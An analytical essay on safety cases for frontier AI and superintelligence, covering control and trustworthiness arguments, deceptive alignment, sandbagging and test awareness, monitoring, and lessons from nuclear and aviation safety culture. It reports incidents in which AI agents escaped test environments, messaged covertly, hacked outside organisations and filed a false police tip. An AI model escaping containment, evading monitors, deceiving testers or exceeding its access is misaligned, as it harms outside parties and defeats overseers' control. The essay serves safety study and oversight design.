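| Control | The AI might try, but safeguards would stop it | Mock attacks on the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | Behaviour in tests, readings of its internal states |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe | The advisers' record and the reasons for trusting them |

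The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe is the easiest to establish, because the developer doesn't need to know the model's goals. It is also the first to fail as models become more capable, since a superintelligence could presumably cause one. The tests become less reliable even before that point, once models are capable enough to do badly on them deliberately.

A control argument can last longer. The developer assumes the worst about the model's aims and has a red team attack the safeguards as the model might. This is sensible as long as the red team can do anything the model can do. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues followed such arguments from present AI agents up to superintelligence and concluded that a convincing control case for a superintelligent agent would require research breakthroughs. The difficulty is that nobody can describe or imitate such an attacker,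 which also prevents anyone from writing a design basis threat for a superintelligence.

An AI system could in principle be trustworthy at any level of ability, because if it doesn't want to cause a catastrophe, it won't cause one on purpose. But the developer needs evidence of what the system wants, and much of that evidence gets weaker as models learn to recognise tests and to reason without writing anything down.

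Deference is meant for AI so advanced that people can no longer judge the evidence themselves and would rely on other AI systems to do it. There is a precedent for this, since people already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. But they can usually check an expert's earlier advice against what happened, and they have some idea of the expert's motives. A developer would first have to show that the AI advisers were competent and honest, and showing honesty would again require an argument about trustworthiness. If the advisers were weaker than the system they were judging, they would be easier to vouch for but also easier to fool.

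A safety case for a superintelligence would probably have to depend on the trustworthiness of the system or its advisers. Developers currently have less reliable evidence for this kind of argument than for any other.

### Did AI researchers borrow only the name?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan have a more basic complaint, that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. This complaint applies to present models as well.

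Clymer and colleagues introduce safety cases as something that six British industries already use, and Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues do much the same in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Feakins and colleagues argue that this record supports using safety cases for AI only if AI developers also adopt the practices behind it. Otherwise, they say, developers are presenting evidence at release and should describe it that way.

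One missing practice is considering the system's whole life. Clymer and colleagues wrote about a "deployment window" and focused on decisions about release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many checks. By contrast, Feakins and colleagues say, AI developers call a model safe because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. A full safety case would begin before training, with choices about data and design, and continue until the developer retired the model.

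Another is hazard analysis. AI researchers have mostly started from catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask what happens to hazards that cause less harm, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users. In other industries, developers keep a hazard log recording each danger, what they have done about it and what risk remains. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI companies already publish much of what a log would need, including test results and descriptions of new models' risks.

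They also disagree with Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI, who implied that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments probably matter more as systems become more capable, because the less anyone can see inside a model, the more its safety depends on the people around it.

The criticism is somewhat one-sided. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the system's whole life. Buhl and colleagues also wanted governments to support research and outside reviewers, and to consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. These recommendations suggest that they saw a safety case as more than a set of test results.

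AI researchers also have a reason to put so much weight on the finished model. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications, known ways of failing and components whose behaviour engineers understand. AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. They may know exactly which documents they removed from its training data and still not know whether it can design a pathogen. An aircraft engineer can calculate the effect of strengthening a bracket, so a record of that decision is much better evidence than a record of the removed documents.

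Still, a model's training history can change what a test result means. For example, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and anyone who knew this would have distrusted the apparent drop in shortcuts. So Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case has to cover training, though for AI the training record can't replace the tests.

Lee and colleagues propose methods that fit AI better. For instance, when nobody knows the right answer, a developer could argue that an AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces. They apply their approach to a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where a comparison makes sense because officials have done the same job for years. A superintelligence would have no such predecessor to be compared with. Lee and colleagues also want the safety case to change whenever the model does. That would be hard even for present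 AI products, because a company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

### A worked case on deceptive alignment

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram found in the safety cases of about three quarters of British military aircraft by 2014. The top goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophe in a stated setting. Below it, the argument is divided into hazardous events, and they work through two of them. One is that the model gives somebody dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want to hide its different aims.

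The goal for deceptive alignment is that developers have controlled the risk sufficiently. A developer must first choose between two published definitions of the term. The argument then divides into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence includes:

- results showing that training made the model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answers;
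- readings of its internal states showing that it recognised evaluations in fewer than X% of examples;
- a reduction of X% in deceptive behaviour from deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall and reason about safety rules before it answers;
- a monitoring system that detects unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy, compared with human reviewers.

The X's are in the original. Feakins and colleagues illustrate the structure of a case and don't claim that anyone could complete it today. Some of the blanks would now be hard to fill with reassuring numbers. For example, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested often considered whether it was in a test, so its developer would have trouble claiming that it seldom recognises one.

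The figure for deliberative alignment has a similar problem. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, in which the technique reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. But OpenAI and Apollo couldn't rule out that the models behaved better partly because they knew they were being tested. If so, the developer might be accepting a much larger risk than it had measured.

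Safety engineering normally accepts some residual risk. British regulators require operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator may stop when a further precaution would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues recognise that accepting residual risk is awkward when the harm is human extinction, because a risk assessment multiplies probability by severity and the severity would appear to be infinite. They think the same principle eases the problem, but it's hard to see how. If the possible loss is that large, almost any precaution is justified, including not building the system. Followed strictly, the principle would seem to forbid building a superintelligence until the chance of disaster was extremely small.

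### Reports on risk instead of arguments for safety

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI companies should focus their disclosures on safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that writing a safety case would distort researchers' thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. The distortion would be worse if everybody knew that the company would continue however weak the argument was.

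Greenblatt would rather have companies publish a risk report that gathers the evidence for and against safety. It would cover misaligned behaviour, security incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and dangers that the evidence can't rule out. Outside experts without a financial interest would read the full report and say publicly whether the company had removed anything important from the public version.

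He also sets out the best objection to his proposal, which is that a developer should have to prove that its system is safe. If there is little evidence either way, people who expect a safety case will conclude that the company hasn't made its argument and shouldn't go ahead, while people who read a risk report may conclude that it should go ahead because there is no strong evidence of danger. AI companies can also avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them.

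Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects companies to respond by writing bad safety cases. He doubts that "they can't show it's safe" would persuade anyone powerful to stop the companies. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it. One reader replied that the title of a document would do little to make researchers more candid about extreme dangers.

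Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old argument about paper safety. They say a safety case, done properly, is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his point about evidence but not the one about incentives. The Nimrod's safety case came from a field with decades of practice, yet its writers still set out to confirm what they already believed. Haddon-Cave's proposed remedy, the risk case, was close to Greenblatt's, but Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

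Developers will have little direct evidence about superintelligence, because no such system has ever existed. How to decide when evidence is scarce therefore matters more than the choice of document. A rule that permits whatever nobody has shown to be dangerous would permit almost anything. A safety case at least has the right default, since developers must show that a system is safe before they deploy it. But that default has no effect unless somebody is prepared to stop the deployment when developers can't make the case.

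### A more sceptical method

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, find that AI developers use them with too little scepticism. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of the method. To counter these, they propose a stricter version called Assurance 2.0.

It allows only five kinds of step in an argument. One of them, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. The writers must then state and defend a separate claim that the parts cover the whole. In the cyberattack example, the company would have had to claim that an attack could come only from users or the model itself. A reviewer who thought of a thief would have shown that claim to be false.

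A doubt about any part of a safety case is called a defeater. Anyone can raise one, and the writers must either refute it or openly accept it as a residual risk. They keep refuted defeaters on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been considered. Writers can also reverse the case by starting from the claim that the system is unsafe and trying to refute it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what its users want to conclude. For example, "The model completed three of 50 hacking tasks" is a measured claim, while "The model can't help anyone do $1 billion of damage" is a useful claim. The writers of a safety case need a theory to get from one to the other. Engineers have a theory for some tests of aircraft software that explains what a clean result implies about the program, but red-teaming still lacks one.

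Evidence should also count only as much as it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose reviewers are weighing whether a model is aligned after it has behaved well in a series of tests:

odds after = odds before × P(good behaviour | aligned) / P(good behaviour | misaligned)

Say they start out 90% confident that the model is aligned (odds of 9 to 1), and an aligned model would always pass the tests. If a misaligned model would pass only 1 time in 100, a pass raises their confidence to 99.9%. If a misaligned model would recognise the tests and pass 9 times in 10, a pass raises their confidence only to 90.9%. The test report would look the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why a longer list of passed tests needn't make a safety case for superintelligence much stronger.

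The strictest requirement in Assurance 2.0 is that a finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers can't conceive of any new information that would change their conclusion. This is demanding but meaningful for an autopilot, since experienced engineers can think of most of what might go wrong with one. It is much weaker protection for a superintelligence, because a system that is better than its reviewers at finding possibilities might well think of something they can't.

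At the end of a safety case, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for judgements of how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. An engineer might be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The remaining 5% is the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues showed that this chance can outweigh a tiny calculated risk when a disaster could kill everyone.

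### Who has to understand the case?

A careful safety case is useful only to people who read it. Safety cases for offshore installations now run to 400 to 800 pages, according to the Hazards Forum, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a short statement of why the system is safe and under what conditions. They also suggest using language models to turn ordinary sentences into formal logic that software can check.

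AI could also make the problem worse by producing a long and coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that reviewers also assess the decision-makers' understanding. They say a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. It is no longer enough when an AI may have written much of it and everyone is in a hurry.

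Under their method, the person who decides whether to use a system has to understand the decision, why people have framed it that way, the system in its surroundings, and the argument for its safety. The person must be able to explain each one, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The person also writes down what they don't understand and whether that matters. The result is itself a small assurance case, whose main claim is "my understanding is sufficient to make this decision".

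Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robot company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people, and considered the danger that the agent was scheming. Working through the case led them to change the plan as well as its justification. For example, the company might claim that it would take the agent out of service if it misbehaved. The team found three timing problems with this claim: time passes between noticing the misbehaviour and responding, AI may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and some of the agent's code may already be in robots that customers have bought.

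They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to a real decision-maker. They also applied the method to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the evidence is more theoretical and the stakes are much higher. They found that the method still worked but would need more detailed arguments, and that the necessary understanding would probably be spread across several people.

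This requirement conflicts with Clymer and colleagues' argument from deference. If people rely on AI advisers because a superintelligence has become too complicated for them, they may not be able to predict what it will do or challenge the reasons for trusting it. Barrett and colleagues question relying on AI to solve AI safety unless the people in charge also gain the understanding they need. They add that discovering that a highly advanced AI can't be understood may itself be useful. Having to record that finding would at least give a decision-maker a stated reason to refuse.

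### What developers have written so far

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks have both included safety cases, and some of the resulting work is public. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case about scheming that Barrett and colleagues used as the starting point for their robot company. The researchers tested whether models could reason about evading oversight and about their own situation. Their inability argument was that a model that failed these tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level. The argument was reasonable for those models, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests. Barrett led a separate review of the case in 2026.

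Customers who build on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case of this kind for the model itself, because they could include it in the safety case for their own product. Barrett and colleagues say frontier developers don't currently supply such cases.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports, the first of which was 104 pages long. METR reviewed one section of a later report, providing the kind of outside comment Greenblatt had asked for, although Anthropic kept the right to veto the review.

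In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability.

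That is an unusually frank admission. A new reactor would be unlikely to get a licence if its operator told inspectors that its behaviour might become harder to explain each time the power went up. OpenAI treats the same difficulty as a reason to keep improving its documents while training continues.

The guidelines do meet some of the critics' demands. They cover training, so OpenAI has to make its safety argument before the release stage, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documents are to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. OpenAI also wants to track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.

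After a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. This resembles the defeaters in Assurance 2.0, with the advantage that someone is assigned to find them. It also partly answers Greenblatt's objection, because at least one person starts out trying to show that the case is wrong.

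Senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the case. Auditors are to have enough access to check the case's claims.

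When 卜 wrote, OpenAI was still implementing these measures. By November, it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. However, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model.

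## Which lessons about organisations carry over?

A veto over a training run is only useful if the person holding it hears about problems in time and is willing to stop the work. Sociologists have studied for decades why only some organisations manage this. Their three best-known theories have partly conflicting implications for AI developers.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory around the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators didn't realise that a relief valve had stuck open, because a light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Workers had also left two valves in the backup cooling system shut after maintenance, and a paper tag hid one of the lights that would have revealed this. The operators could probably have coped with any one of these faults, but the combination produced readings that nobody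 in the control room could make sense of.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't see. Coupling is tight when one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely spreads before anyone can react. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought people should give up nuclear power.

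The theory predicts that an AI developer will have accidents however good its staff are, because thousands of AI agents may share computers, tools and data in ways nobody has mapped. It also predicts that safeguards will sometimes cause accidents, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan found an example involving American nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could check on the station if it went silent. In January 1968 the bomber on duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

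### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Crews on US aircraft carriers land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are very young and soon leave. Air traffic controllers keep thousands of airliners apart. Both have far fewer serious accidents than one would expect given the work.

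The Berkeley researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Their members take small errors seriously, and junior staff can interrupt the work. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to land bases until they found the tool, and the next day the officers held a ceremony to commend the sailor. When a carrier is busy, authority passes from the most senior person to whoever knows most about the problem. Air traffic controllers help one another watch for conflicts when traffic is heavy.

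According to this theory, an AI developer can run dangerous systems safely if it rewards people for reporting mistakes, lets them stop the work, and spends money on backup. Perrow's followers object that backup adds complexity. They also doubt that an organisation can give people on the spot the freedom to deal with surprises while keeping the strict central control that a fast-moving system needs. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carrier crews switch between local freedom and central control every day.

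Perrow started from accidents and the Berkeley group from successes, so neither side chose its cases at random. Sagan tried to test the theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so seemed to support the Berkeley view. He found many close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

### Getting used to danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in such weather, but managers overruled them.

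The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers who approved the space shuttle Challenger's final launch had largely followed the rules. That is more worrying than the knowing gamble many people believed they had taken. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings on several earlier flights, which the design didn't allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found that the seal had held, and accepted the risk. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which a departure from the standard becomes the new standard because nothing terrible has happened yet. By 1986 the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

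The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but that record was too short to show that the risk was low. If each flight had a 12% chance of losing its crew, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 5%. The programme eventually lost 2 of its 135 flights, and at that rate the chance of such a record is about 70%.

The second loss was *Columbia*, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, although the specification didn't allow it, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. By then NASA had had years to study Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, so knowing about the pattern was not enough to stop it from recurring.

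Vaughan's theory predicts that an AI developer will gradually accept behaviour that would once have alarmed it, while completing all the required paperwork. It also suggests a danger in the close-knit culture that the Berkeley researchers admired, because people who share assumptions can get used to the same warning signs. Perrow didn't count *Challenger* as a normal accident, because engineers had warned about the part that failed.

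### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies. Using *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, they describe four mechanisms and look for each in AI:

- Production pressure. Companies race one another, and the United States races China, so safety work looks like a delay.
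- False assurance from earlier success. Each model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- Structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and leaders work in separate parts of the company, and a warning can get lost between them without anyone hiding it.
- Weak independent oversight. Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did certification work on behalf of the FAA.

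Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have all four at once, without NASA's mature procedures or Boeing's five decades of experience with the 737. A company could therefore complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. They want safety staff with the power to halt a release, written answers to every safety objection, and outside evaluators whom the companies do not fund or control. They also want developers to bear the burden of proof at every stage of a release.

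They acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. The full evidence for normalisation is available only after a disaster, and the signs they point to, such as revised safety policies and departing researchers, would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. O-ring damage is easier to measure than a worrying tendency in a model. AI companies also talk about their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. To distinguish drift from learning, they suggest checking whether a company's policies change in response to new safety information or to competitors' moves.

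The theory is also of little use for predicting disaster, because normalisation of deviance occurs even in industries with excellent safety records. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in every industry examined, including aviation and nuclear power. Finding it in an AI company is a reason to fix it, but only weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

Kroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a wider set of disasters. They argue that people usually knew about the danger but had social, political or economic reasons not to act, so these were not the freak accidents they are commonly believed to be. At Boeing, for example, managers told regulators that the software behind the 737 MAX crashes had already performed well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions throughout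 the software industry, including constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news. Their remedies include senior safety posts and real rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

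On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report says the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They fixed what they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

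The leaders handling the problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

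Perrow's theory explains part of this. OpenAI had provided the shared service partly to limit the agents' direct access to the internet, and the agents used it to communicate and get out. But the coupling was not tight, since staff had more than six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in, and two weeks after the June alert. The incident looks more like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described, and like a failure to respond as the crew of the *Carl Vinson* did to a missing tool.

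After the break-in, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the rule applies to the most severe alerts.

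OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that another research model gained limited internet access in September, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The recurrence suggests that the first fixes were incomplete. The company also seems to have become quicker to act, since it paused over a smaller incident.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic paused some training too, after its own models had hacked other organisations, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

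Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

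By Barkett and colleagues' test, these responses look like learning, since both companies tightened their rules after safety incidents and made sacrifices to do so. But OpenAI's decisions in June and early July look like normalisation. NASA and the nuclear industry also learned a great deal after their disasters. With a superintelligence, how an organisation responds to warnings before any harm occurs matters most, and OpenAI did worst at this.

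### How nuclear operators policed one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They caught the mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in writing that the same events could have much worse results elsewhere, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

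American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to share lessons and inspect one another's plants. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit each site, watch people work and grade the plant. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and the commission relies on INPO to oversee some training.

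The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up why the utilities accepted this. After Three Mile Island they believed that one more accident anywhere could finish the whole industry, so a badly run plant in another state threatened them all. They could also be open with one another because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so helping another plant did them little harm.

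INPO could also put pressure on companies. Chief executives learned how their plants compared with others, and insurers used INPO's judgements to set premiums. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, though, INPO had pressed for improvements for years without much success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then strongly criticised the company's management, and its two top executives left. Self-regulation worked there because a government regulator could close the plant.

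Safety was also good for business. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Everyone in the industry could also count unplanned shutdowns and compare the numbers.

The record isn't perfect. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO also has trouble attracting newcomers. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, and an adviser to another said it was too early to commit. Companies without a long shared history are hesitating to join, which is a discouraging sign for AI.

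### Robinson and Bhardwaj

David Robinson was one of two people who urged AI companies in October 2026 to learn from these industries. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, and quit after three and a half years at the company with an essay in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer suits systems as capable as its new ones. He wants the slow planning and layers of backup found in nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026).

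OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. Constantin notes that in the same week it shelved the launch of a model that had failed its internal safety tests, which a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to do.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj focuses more on relations between companies. He considers government regulation essential but asks whether the companies can act sooner, and he proposes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. Like Rees, he calls the firms hostages of one another.

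The comparison with the nuclear industry only partly holds. AI companies have the same reason to police one another, since a disaster could bring down all of them, but they also have a strong reason to copy whoever takes the most risks. A utility gained nothing when another utility ran its reactor recklessly, whereas an AI company may lose customers to a reckless rival, and Bhardwaj himself says that one firm's recklessness may compel others to follow. AI companies would also have to let competitors' experts see their most valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore need more government pressure behind it than the original had.

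Robinson's proposal avoids this problem because a company could start on it alone. He writes that AI companies don't know how to work this way, "but other people do". That is true of shift handovers, backup systems and the power to stop work. But *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) points out that the nuclear industry learned much of this by trial and error, and nobody has had comparable practice with a superintelligence. Robinson's claim is also more modest than the comparison with reactors suggests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him as writing that a place where such incidents happen is "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we ...". That could be true even if a careful organisation weren't safe enough either.

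### Outside auditors

Governments have started to ask for some of the independent oversight that INPO and the NRC provide. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. They promised strong internal controls, board supervision and independent external audits. Steinbock objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) that nothing enforces these promises, which President Trump called "morally binding".

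Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before the standards are. Illinois law will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI has supported two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

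An audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its written policy could have found that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover its hacking tests, if the policy required that coverage. The same auditor might have passed the 737 MAX's flight software, which met its certification requirements. INPO's inspectors can go beyond the documents because they have run reactors themselves. Barkett and colleagues observe that in AI, most people with comparable experience work for the companies under review.

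### When a checklist becomes a ritual

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often perform safety activities for their own sake. They describe much auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because nobody has shown that these activities lead to safer outcomes. Pilots say their checklists are "written in blood", because people died before the items were added. An AI developer that copies the checklist format has no such history behind its items. It may tick off tests without knowing whether passing them makes an accident less likely, and feel safer than it should.

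This is a strong objection to borrowing technical procedures, but a weaker one to borrowing rules about people. A company doesn't need to understand how a model works to make sure that a team's warning reaches the person who can stop a test. It can also check whether such a rule works, for example by planting a realistic false alarm without telling the staff on call and seeing whether they stop the run. If they don't, the company has learned that the rule doesn't work before a real emergency.

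But even rules about people depend partly on technical judgement. The responders on 27 June correctly identified what the agents were doing but still thought the test could continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have forced a pause only if somebody had classed the alert as severe. The operators at Three Mile Island had all the authority they needed, but they misunderstood the reactor.

### Would a well-run company be enough?

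A company needs good organisation to build a harmless superintelligence without relying on luck, though a careless company could conceivably build one by chance. Monitoring, testing and safety cases all produce warnings, but the Hugging Face incident showed that a company can receive a warning and continue anyway.

Good organisation is very unlikely to be enough. The high-reliability organisations that the Berkeley group studied understood their technology well and had practised with it thousands of times. Their methods helped them use that knowledge consistently. An aircraft carrier's crew knows that a loose tool on deck can destroy an engine, and that picking it up removes the danger. AI developers often can't tell which anomalies matter or when they have fixed one.

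One of the Berkeley lessons could even be dangerous if developers applied it literally. Carrier crews let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision. If developers followed that rule, a superintelligence would usually make the decisions. They would have to keep the authority to stop it while understanding the situation less well than it did, which nobody has had to do on a carrier or at a reactor.

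A company that took the other lessons seriously would stop whenever its models did something it couldn't explain, and wait until it could. With present methods it would have to stop often, and some stops might last years.

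## Does the lack of an established playbook mean that new methods are needed?

A company that pauses a model until someone can explain its behaviour is relying on an explanation being found. Nobody has a proven way to explain a superintelligence's behaviour, and people who otherwise disagree accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares say so in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, quit in May 2024 and complained that safety was taking second place to new products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, made a similar point to Yudkowsky and Soares in their reply, saying that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

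People who agree that there is no established playbook draw different conclusions from its absence. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop trying to build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman thought that empirical understanding would help show how to proceed, and OpenAI has since described safety as a science that it learns by releasing models and studying what happens, because theory alone can't predict every problem. Other researchers conclude that the field has to invent new methods. All three camps must be relying on something besides the lack of a playbook to reach their conclusions.

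### What the missing playbook shows

Every technology once lacked a playbook, because a playbook records what has already succeeded. A sound method can therefore exist for years before it appears in one. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, after steam boilers had been exploding for about a century. Fermi had no manual for reactors in 1942, but he had good physics and instruments, and his first reactor worked safely.

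| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Apply the old methods properly | The assumptions behind them still hold for a superintelligence |
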